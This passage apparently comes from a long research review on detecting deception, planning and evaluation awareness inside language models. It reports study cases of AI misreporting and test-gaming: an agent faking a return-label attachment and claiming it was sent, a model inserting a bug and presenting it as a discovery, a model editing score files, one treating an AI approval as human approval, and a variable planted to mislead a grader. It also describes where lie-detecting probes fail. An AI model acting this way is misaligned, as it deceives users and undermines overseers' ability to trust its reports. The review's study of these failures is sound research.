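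The Apollo-style probe also flagged innocent text, especially fiction. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allowed it to omit or play down information. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on overt lies classified it correctly. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the Apollo-style probe flags truthful answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

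### Probes that detect obedience

Von Klinski and colleagues found strong evidence that probes meant to detect truthfulness can favor answers that follow instructions over answers that are correct. In one test, the user asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested ranked the wrong answers as more truthful, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception scored 0.956, but it ranked wrong answers above correct ones on two of the other four tests.

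Von Klinski and colleagues' main dataset has 8,916 replies from three models, which answered factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, such as an astrologer or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes separated the true replies from the false ones with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But a probe could do this just by detecting which system prompt came before the reply. When they placed both replies after the character's prompt, the AUROC of one version of the Apollo probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438. The AUROC of a probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

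They also trained a new probe on examples that included questions where the system prompt required the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 with the shared prompt. Its perfect score on the test with brackets is less impressive, since they had designed the training data to remove that confusion, and there are probably other confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did nearly perfectly on the tests for obedience and two other suspected shortcuts, but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the character's prompt.

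### Which lies do the detectors miss?

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) collects several kinds of lies that language models generated. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of these kinds, using activations from Mistral Small 3.1 24B. The table gives the probes' AUROCs at an earlier and a later layer.

| What the model does | Logistic probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
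|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction to convince the user of a falsehood about itself | 0.76 / 0.84 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Denies having information about the user's gender, after training to keep it secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Chooses a wrong answer to a question about biosecurity or cybersecurity in a harmful context | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

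The probes in the last column also had the advantage of reading activations from a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive. Sparse autoencoder features did not clearly help in a separate comparison on Gemma 2 27B.

An AUROC of 0.13 means that, given an honest answer and a deceptive one, the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive 87 percent of the time. Reversing the probe would fix that, but an investigator would have to know in advance which kind of lie to expect. Llama 3.3 70B had a similar AUROC, 0.12, in the original benchmark. Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the representation of denying hazardous knowledge is inverted relative to that of ordinary fabrication. Obedience could also explain the result, since a model that denies such knowledge may be doing what its safety training rewards. The labels are another concern, because Cooney and colleagues found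 errors in the data on lies in harmful contexts.

A lie detector can score well overall and still fail on the lies that matter most, those the model wasn't told to tell. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on Llama 3.3 70B, but only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive replies in that test came without an instruction to deceive. When the two groups were scored separately, the study's detectors for Llama models had AUROCs between 0.90 and 1.00 on instructed deception and between 0.53 and 0.72 on uninstructed deception.

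Cooney and colleagues found a similar gap between prompted and trained lies. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt induced the lie. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so chance is 0.50. On the trained model organisms, it fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the Apollo-style probe, from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe, and from 0.85 to 0.50 for a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated questions.

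The Apollo-style probe seems to have failed partly because of its threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chats. Its AUROC on trained lies was still 0.75, so many lies scored higher than honest answers but fell below the threshold. The "Did you lie?" probe did well when the model was prompted to keep the user's gender secret, but much worse when the model was fine-tuned to do so, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the signal.

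A language model that read the chain of thought was best at detecting the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favoured this detector, because Cooney and colleagues had used the chain of thought to verify the tested models' hidden beliefs and had removed replies whose reasoning did not clearly show the belief.

### Agents that misreport their work

When a model acts as an agent, researchers can compare its report with a record of what it did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated applications, with pressures such as a misleading compliance notice or a broken tool. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent said so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label.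 The dishonest agent scored higher on task completion.

An AI judge compared each report with the evidence available to the agent at the time. It found no deception in 472 runs of Claude Opus 5, 7 cases in 405 runs of GPT-6 Astra, and 114 in 459 runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most were outright false claims, such as reporting that emails had been deleted when none had. The judge did not count failures that the agent admitted. Zhang and colleagues define deception by its effect on the user, so their labels don't show whether a model intended to mislead.

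They also trained probes on the transcripts. The probe for false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979, but with a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1 percent of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs. It caught 21 at 2 percent and all 37 at 5 percent. If the errors were independent, even the 1 percent threshold would flag about 15 percent of non-deceptive runs of average length (16 turns).

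Zhang and colleagues replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and applied these probes to its activations rather than Gemini's. The result shows that a model reading the transcripts represents something that correlates with false reports, but it can't show that Gemini represented its own reports as false.

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of deception in an agent's activations. They gave Qwen3-14B tasks that it could not complete properly, for example because a file or tool was missing. In each run, they identified the decisive step, where the agent first showed whether it would be honest or deceptive, for instance by admitting that a file was missing or by inventing it. Their detector averaged the activations from the steps before this one and compared them with those from known honest and deceptive runs.

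The detector had an AUROC of 0.894 when it used every step before the decisive one, and 0.904 when it left out the last seven of those steps. Only long runs have steps left once seven are removed, so the two figures may not cover the same runs. The detectors were near chance after the first step of a run, with an AUROC of 0.512, but averaged 0.800 after ten steps, so the signal appears to build up during the task.

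An early signal may reflect a state that makes fabrication more likely, rather than a plan to deceive. An agent may be in such a state when it has tried several broken tools in a row, and someone reading the transcript might notice the same thing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they labelled behaviour, not intent.

They also steered the agent towards honesty whenever the detector predicted deception, which raised the share of honest outcomes from 50 to 71.6 percent. Of the 216 flagged runs that would have ended in deception, 121 ended honestly. But 13 of the 48 flagged runs that would have ended honestly became deceptive. Steering along this direction clearly affects the outcome, though not always as intended.

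### Words that accompany misconduct

The J-lens can give some idea of what a model represents about its own conduct, which a probe's score doesn't indicate. Anthropic used the lens on transcripts from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception, and persisted while the model wavered between fabricating a bug and trying again to find a real one. In another case, the model had to improve a system's performance and instead edited the file that contained the scores. "Realistic" appeared in the sentence where it decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The model also once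 had an AI agent under its control approve an action, then treated the approval as if it came from a human. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it took the action.

The transcripts already showed the misconduct. The readings add some evidence that the model represented its actions as fake or unsafe while carrying them out, which makes an innocent mistake less likely. But the J-lens also picks up words that a model is about to write, so the reading of "fake" at the verb "add" may partly reflect the next few sentences. The cases were also selected, and they don't show how often the same words appear in the readings when a model is behaving well.

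The words can also refer to someone else's deception. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned earlier, the lens showed "fake", "fraud", "injection" and "poison" as the model read fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model had apparently recognised a prompt injection, but it ignored the results without telling the user and reported research progress that it had invented. When the user asked whether it had seen the results, "transparency" and "honest" appeared. The model's apparent suspicion helps explain why it left out the search results, but not why it invented the research progress.

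None of these audit readings involved an intervention. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug and now had to summarise its progress. The training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real). Ablating J-lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25, so the training worked largely through those directions. This is causal evidence about representations that favour honesty, but not about those that produce a lie.

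### A model trained to cheat

*Verbalizable Representations* also describes a model organism that MacDiarmid and colleagues built to study reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). They trained it on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and became misaligned more broadly. Later safety training removed the misbehaviour from ordinary chats but not from coding work.

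Anthropic's researchers gave each stage of this model 40 ordinary coding requests. One was for a function to check credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on. The researchers forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the activations at that token. In the comparison model, which lacked the special training, the lens showed words such as "code" and "request". In all three later stages, it showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". Across the 40 requests, such words were common in the later stages and almost absent from the comparison model.

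The researchers interpret the words as a representation of deceptive intent. However, the words were already common after training on the documents alone, before the model had practised cheating. They may therefore partly reflect the subject of the documents, much as a model trained on false facts about baking keeps representing baking. On the other hand, they did not appear on requests unrelated to coding, became more common after the model learned to cheat, and became less common after safety training. The lens evidently detected something connected with the model's bad training, but this does not show that the model intended to deceive the person asking about credit cards.

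Lying may weaken the signal researchers look for. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception* includes a small J-lens experiment on two models. In both, the readout related to what the customer was owed was weaker at the moment of decision when the prompt explicitly called for deception. If this holds more widely, investigators who count a false statement as a lie only when they find a strong representation of the truth alongside it will miss some lies.

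### The macro in Mythos Preview

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount a training case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on testing the model. The model had to complete a task without using macros (shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used=True" to the script. Explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. The model's written output contained no such reasoning.

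The model appears to have recognised a violation while committing it, but anyone who compared the variable with the rest of the script might suspect the same. An NLA can also turn a plausible inference into a confident false claim. The explanation would be stronger evidence if it had predicted something the script did not already suggest.

### 491 or 492?

During the audit of Opus 4.6, automated tests found that the model sometimes ignored wrong or surprising tool outputs. In one case, described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a tool to return 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The user had told the model to use the tool. The system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but instructed the model to report results accurately.

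The answer was correct, so a detector of false statements should not flag it. The omission is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues might count it as concealment, because the user had asked for a calculation with the tool and had no way of learning that the tool had failed. The model may have been trying to hide the tool's result, or it may just have relied on its own arithmetic.

The NLA explanations suggested that the model had already worked out 491. They also mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. If the model had been planning to mislead the user, these mentions should have appeared earlier, perhaps when the tool returned 492. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered a discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive.

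In the attribution graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the original problem, before it had called the tool. When it answered, it also drew on the tool's output, but less strongly. This is good evidence that 491 came from the model's own calculation, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't mention 492.

The claim that there was no plan depends on the absence of certain words at earlier tokens. This is fairly weak evidence, because the NLA reads only one layer and can leave things out. J-lens readings from another account of Opus 4.6 silently correcting a tool also cast some doubt on the claim. "Hiding" appeared as the model called the tool, before any wrong result had come back, and "secret" appeared immediately after the wrong result. Anthropic's researchers attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which presented tool calls as private, and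 the same could be true of "secret". Running the same prompt with a working tool would help test this. If "secret" still appeared after a correct result, that would be evidence that it came from the prompt rather than from a plan to deceive.

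## Can planning and step-by-step composition be seen inside a model?

Words about deception appeared only when Claude Opus 4.6 answered, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that it had not planned to hide the number 492. Timing is easier to interpret when researchers know in advance which steps a computation should contain, so two-step questions and rhyming couplets are good test cases. A two-step question has a middle result that the model never writes down, and a couplet has an ending that a careful writer would choose before writing the words that lead to it.

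### A hidden middle step

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne and answers "Paris". It may first work out that the country is France and then look up the capital, or it may have learned a direct link from champagne and capitals to Paris. A researcher can test this by replacing the model's representation of France with that of China, leaving "champagne" as it is. The answer should change to "Beijing" if the model uses the middle step and stay "Paris" if it doesn't.

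Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin", and an attribution graph showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for Dallas, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed those for naming a capital, it gave words that weren't capitals. The model seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

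Gurnee and colleagues later repeated the test with J-lens directions, as in the swap of "spider" for "ant" described earlier, and the swaps succeeded in 54 to 70 percent of trials. Because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on words, they also tested representations built without it. For each middle step, such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that hinted at it in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the middle steps. They split the result into a combination of 25 J-lens directions and a remainder; the J-lens part held roughly 10 to 15 percent of the variance. Across 90 questions, swapping the J-lens part changed the answer to match the new middle step in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 percent, and in 6 percent when the researchers also kept that swap from changing the J-space in later layers.

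If a model builds answers out of parts, the same intermediate step should work for many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced France with China inside the model on prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. They then tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures involved concepts that were barely present in the lens before the swap. The model may handle those concepts outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

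The middle step can also be something the model has just computed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a passage with fixed line lengths and had to give the first letter of the number of characters per line. It answered "F", for a number in the forties. When the researchers replaced the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, it answered "S". In another test, the model had to choose between A and B after learning how its last choice had turned out. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the lens before it answered, and when the researchers swapped the two strategies, its choice reversed.

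### Could the middle step contain the answer?

Neel Nanda, who reviewed the study alongside Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, considered two less interesting explanations for a successful swap. One is that replacing France with China would also remove a little Paris and add a little Beijing, because of the overlap mentioned earlier. The other is that the words might be related in a regular way, with "Paris" roughly equal to "French" plus "capital city". The model could then detect these two properties separately and add them, without looking up the capital of France.

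If either explanation were right, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the middle step, or better, at every layer. Suppose swapping the country works only because each country's direction overlaps with its capital's. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.2, replacing France with China moves the activation only a fifth as far from Paris towards Beijing as replacing Paris with Beijing would. If instead France and Paris both depend on a shared "French" direction, the two swaps should have similar effects.

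If the model really computes the answer in two steps, the pattern should be different. Before the model looks up the capital, it represents France but not yet Paris. Swapping Paris for Beijing at this stage should have little effect, because there is hardly any representation of Paris to remove and the lookup will still produce Paris later. Swapping France for China should change what the model looks up. After the lookup, swapping Paris for Beijing should work better.

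Sonnet 4.5 showed the pattern expected from a two-step computation. Swapping the middle step had a larger effect in the middle layers, and swapping the answer matched it only in later layers. The 17 percent gap reported earlier reflects this delay. Nanda regards this as good evidence against both alternatives. However, the comparison included only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it provides little evidence about the questions on which the swap failed. In his team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were also about equally effective on some of the prompts he looked at, so a shared direction could still explain those results.

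### Arithmetic, layer by layer

With longer calculations, researchers can check whether several results appear in the right order. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has the intermediate results 21 and 42, and it correctly answered 49. None of the three numbers appeared in the J-lens in roughly the first third of the layers. They then rose in the rankings together until 21 reached first place about 71 percent of the way through the model. The number 42 reached first place about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers.

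In patching experiments, the numbers affected the answer at the same depths where the lens showed them. Directions computed from average activations, without the lens, gave the same bands of layers, which Nanda says rules out many ways the result could be spurious. The exact boundaries are less certain because the researchers sampled 25 evenly spaced layers, so a gap of 8 points is only about two samples wide.

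These results show the order of the operations but not how the model carries out each one. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated that the total was near 92, while the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign that it had used this method.

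### What fails without the J-space

Swapping individual concepts tests one step at a time. The ablation experiment described earlier shows more broadly which tasks depend on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, and accuracy on two-step questions collapsed. They kept the direction for any word among the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, because removing it might simply have prevented the model from writing its answer.

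They tested 14 tasks. The ablation barely affected tasks such as answering multiple-choice questions, classifying sentiment, finding an answer in a passage, picking the odd one out, and judging whether a sentence was acceptable. On others, such as trivia questions, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a Caesar cipher (in which each letter is shifted a fixed distance along the alphabet), the ablated Sonnet 4.5 fell well below the smaller Haiku 4.5. On ordinary text, the ablated model stayed fluent but sometimes lost track of things it had to infer, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species' name.

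The researchers interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing. But in most of the tasks the model could still do, it could choose from a few options or copy words from the text, while most of the tasks it failed required it to produce something new. This difference better explains why it failed trivia questions, which often need only one fact. The school maths results described earlier support the researchers' interpretation, because writing out the working helped even though it meant producing more text. The J-space may therefore matter both for holding intermediate results and for retrieving what to write.

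### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A model can use an intermediate step without planning, since it may just compute one thing after another. To look for planning, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of poetry, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing a sensible line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

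The attribution graph for "rabbit" traced back to the newline, the token between the two lines. There, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promoted those words at the end of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit." When they suppressed both candidates at the newline and activated a feature for "green" there, "green" became the likely last word. The same change at other tokens had no effect, so activating the feature didn't simply make "green" more likely wherever it was applied.

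The graph for "like", an earlier word in the line, was evidence that the model was working towards the line's ending. The "rabbit" features at the newline promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". In a random sample of 25 poems, activating features for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time. For example, a poem about a bot named Claude ended "who tried to be helpful and green." But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The dictionary may have lacked features for some words, or the model may not always plan.

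The change from "coming fight" to "morning light" described earlier is similar evidence from Sonnet 4.5. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revisited the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, using a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which translates activations into text. At the newline, the NLA's explanation predicted a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation alone is weak evidence that the model had a plan, because a reader could guess the same from a rhyme about a carrot, and Opus 4.6 may have seen the couplet in training, as it had been public since March 2025.

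To test it, the researchers made the edit mentioned earlier, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", and also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then steered the model at the newline with Δ, the difference between the two reconstructed activations:

h → h + α|h| × Δ / |Δ|.

Here h is the original activation and α sets the steering strength. With enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, in roughly equal numbers. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and the model once added a note in brackets explaining that the line was meant to be funny. The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be partly lost when the NLA reconstructs the activation.

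This experiment is better evidence that the newline influences the line's ending than that the model plans the rest of the line around that ending. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the steering overrode the rhyme instead of giving the model a different way to complete it. The researchers' example, "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", starts with the same five words as the line written without steering.

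### Goals, plans and facts stored early

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen, of the University of Amsterdam and Anthropic, count something as planning only if it meets two conditions. The first is forward planning, in which a representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept later. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word or concept fits.

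The second condition excludes facts that a model stores early because they may be useful later. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", the model may represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of Austin need not have influenced that word. Similarly, the facts about basketball that a model retrieves at "Michael Jordan" are available for many possible continuations, and the model may use none of them.

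A probe's success at predicting future words is even weaker evidence of planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict many of the numbers to come, although the model needs no plan to continue. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes three possible sources of a signal about future states: the model may have stored how states are related, it may be computing the consequences of its options, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer on its own. If a probe predicts a route through a maze, for example, the activations might contain the route or only a map from which the probe works it out.

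One of the simplest tests of backward planning is the choice between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" correctly, a model has to write "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen found that the smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of cases that needed it. In a similar test that combined arithmetic with a choice between "is" and "are", some smaller models could do the sum but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

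Removing the features for the planned noun made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying those features by five made it more likely in cases the models had got wrong. These effects could have arisen because the direction for "accountant" overlaps with the one for "an", so the researchers repeated the changes with all the other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, which means that the noun's features worked largely through other features, including ones for choosing an article, and that the models were planning, though only one word ahead.

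### Do open models plan their couplets?

Results on longer plans conflict. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at the end of a couplet's first line, using the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. When steered towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

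The words before the rhyme changed too, but those changes might not have made the new rhyme more likely. To test this, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word, and had the model complete the rest. Every model completed unsteered lines with the intended rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines led to the new rhyme at similar rates. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

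Hanna and Ameisen were more sceptical that Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters plan their rhymes. Steering made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent. But the words the models wrote while steered led into the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The attribution graphs suggest that these models start the second line with little planning, then retrieve the sound they need from the first line as they near the end.

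If a model looks back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme, changing its representation of that line's last word will change the second line's ending even if the model has planned nothing. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore tested the newline separately. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict the rhyme from the newline's activation. Ma and Rui then replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the other rhyme in up to 63 percent of samples, although with only five pairs of prompts, the true figure could plausibly be between 48 and 78 percent. The replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

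The Qwen and Llama models therefore had information about the rhyme at the newline but did not use it from that position. Changing the last word of the first line did affect the rhyme in both. In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme depended on the last word in the early layers and on the newline from around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer from the last word to the newline to five attention heads, the parallel units that copy information between tokens. Maar and colleagues had also found that steering at the newline worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

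An apparent replication of Anthropic's result provides little evidence of planning. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, found that activating a feature for a new rhyming word in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B worked at only one token, which the paper at first called the planning site. A July 2026 correction explains that this was the last token before the rhyming word, and that activating the feature at the newline had no effect in these models. The intervention therefore only made a word more likely just before it was due.

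Part of the disagreement is about how much of the line a plan has to shape. In Gemma 2 9B, the attention heads that Maar and colleagues identified mainly affected predictions towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found that, in a minority of couplets, Qwen had features for an upcoming word, and that these features could set up a short phrase such as "in the night". So open models seem to arrange the last few words around a rhyme at least some of the time. The evidence that a planned word can shape a whole line comes mainly from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

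### How far ahead?

Researchers first looked for planning in networks trained to play games, and Ma and Rui summarise several of these studies. McGrath and colleagues found chess concepts inside AlphaZero, and Jenner and colleagues found evidence that a chess network looks ahead to later moves. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on Othello moves represented the state of the board, and Nanda and colleagues showed that changing this representation changed the model's play. But *Before the Choice* distinguishes representing the current board from representing the positions that could follow. In language models, Pal and colleagues (2023) found information about words beyond the next one in some activations. Later studies decoded the topic of the next paragraph or properties of a story the model had yet to write. Hanna and Ameisen object that, without an intervention, none of this shows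 planning.

Ma and Rui trained probes to predict, from a model's activations, the token a given number of places ahead. On ordinary text, accuracy fell quickly with distance, and at eight places the probes did no better than guessing from how common each token was. In couplets, the rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the newline, but probes at the newline predicted it far more accurately than probes did at that distance on ordinary text. Models evidently carry information further ahead when the task requires it.

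The J-lens may be a poor tool for finding distant plans. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* measured how strongly a small change at one token affects the final layer at each later token. A small share of token pairs accounted for most of the effect. Many of these pairs joined a token to itself or a close neighbour, and the rest involved a few tokens that influence many others or are influenced by many. Since the lens averages these effects, it could easily miss a plan that matters only much later.

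Written reasoning is usually much longer than a couplet, but evidence that models plan far ahead in it is also limited. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer at different points in a chain of thought. On a digit-counting task, the probes stayed near 50 percent until close to the end, then rose above 90 percent. They did better early on when the questions tested knowledge or common sense. The paper attributes this to a rough impression of the answer based on familiar patterns, not to a plan for the reasoning. An early impression can still influence what follows. Maar and colleagues cite work by Turpin and colleagues in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it, and argue that these models must be considering the answer before they write the reasoning.

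An agent may need to plan many actions ahead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, as it navigated towards a goal, choosing among four possible moves at each step. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66 percent of the time. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases and all of the next seven in 3.8 percent.

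The probe predicted all five moves correctly 7.3 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for random guessing. That is roughly equivalent to predicting each move independently with 59 percent accuracy. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because an agent heading for a goal often repeats a move, and much of its route can be predicted from the map. The probe was also a small neural network that might have computed part of the route itself, so the researchers compared probes of different sizes.

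The agent's next move was easier to decode from activations recorded after it had written out its reasoning, but sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode from activations recorded before. The researchers suggest that the model starts with a coarse plan and then concentrates on the next action. Another possible explanation is that it starts with a representation of the whole map. Telling these apart would require changing the decoded route without changing the map, then checking whether the agent's later moves follow the new route.

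Most of this evidence comes from models much smaller than the ones companies now use as agents. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage planning, because the model makes each prediction from the correct preceding text, even where it would have written something else. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistakes, which may encourage more planning. If so, we can infer little about how far ahead current agents plan from small models that have had little of this training.

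## How is situational awareness detected, and does it change behaviour?

Researchers can't tell from a prompt alone whether a model suspects a test, because one model may recognise the test while another takes the prompt for an ordinary request. The middle step of a two-step question is different, because researchers know in advance what to look for. Asking the model whether it suspects a test isn't conclusive either, since the question itself may raise the suspicion.

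Situational awareness includes at least a model's awareness that it is an AI of a certain kind, that someone is testing it, and that something will grade its output. A model can represent one of these without the others. During reinforcement learning, a program grades every answer, though nobody may be testing how the model behaves under temptation. In a safety test, researchers observe the model's behaviour, but its score may not affect its training. Most of the evidence concerns awareness of tests and graders.

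### What the model represents about itself

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens often showed "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot" at the start of a reply, whether the user had asked for a recipe or about the model itself. These words are weak evidence of self-knowledge, because the label "Assistant" comes just before the reply in every conversation.

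In a more informative experiment from the study, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes on which people disagree, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then forced its reply to begin with the option it had rejected. Right after this, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker in the base model, and when the forced choice was a factual error or went against the preferences of someone else in the prompt. In 88 percent of cases, Sonnet went on to argue for the option it had rejected. The model therefore seems to represent a conflict with its own preferences that it doesn't mention, though the lens reading doesn't show that this representation affects anything.

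### Spoken and unspoken suspicion

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search transcripts for remarks such as "this looks like a test". *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses results from AISI to show that this can be misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being under evaluation in 11.0 percent of cases, and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 2.3 percent, which would suggest that awareness was falling. But when AISI asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5 percent of the evaluations and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 percent.

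Answers to a direct question can also mislead. A model that says "evaluation" more readily will recognise more evaluations, but may also raise more false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may put clues together only when someone asks, and that a deceptive model could lie. Researchers therefore check the activations recorded while the model works for signs that it suspects an evaluation.

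### What do the probes detect?

Heidari and colleagues looked for such a signal in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested it on 100 real user prompts from the WildChat collection and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they don't believe. At the best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7 for every model. A control with random directions indicated that an arbitrary direction would not have done as well.

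The AUROC depended a good deal on the layer, and at several layers it fell below 0.5, especially in the Olmo models. In Nemotron, the largest model, the probe on the last token scored about 0.8 in the earliest layers and then fell to around chance. A signal that appears so early is more likely to reflect the prompt's wording or format than a conclusion by the model about why someone wrote it.

Comparison with random directions also can't rule out that the probe detects surface features of test prompts. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat prompts differ in topic, style and length, but argue that these differences are unlikely to dominate the probe because the training pairs held style and content fixed. However, a direction that separates "evaluator" from "real user" may also respond to formal writing, and so would rank many MASK prompts above casual chats even if the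 model had not recognised them as tests. The controlled study of prompt formats described earlier is further reason to take this possibility seriously.

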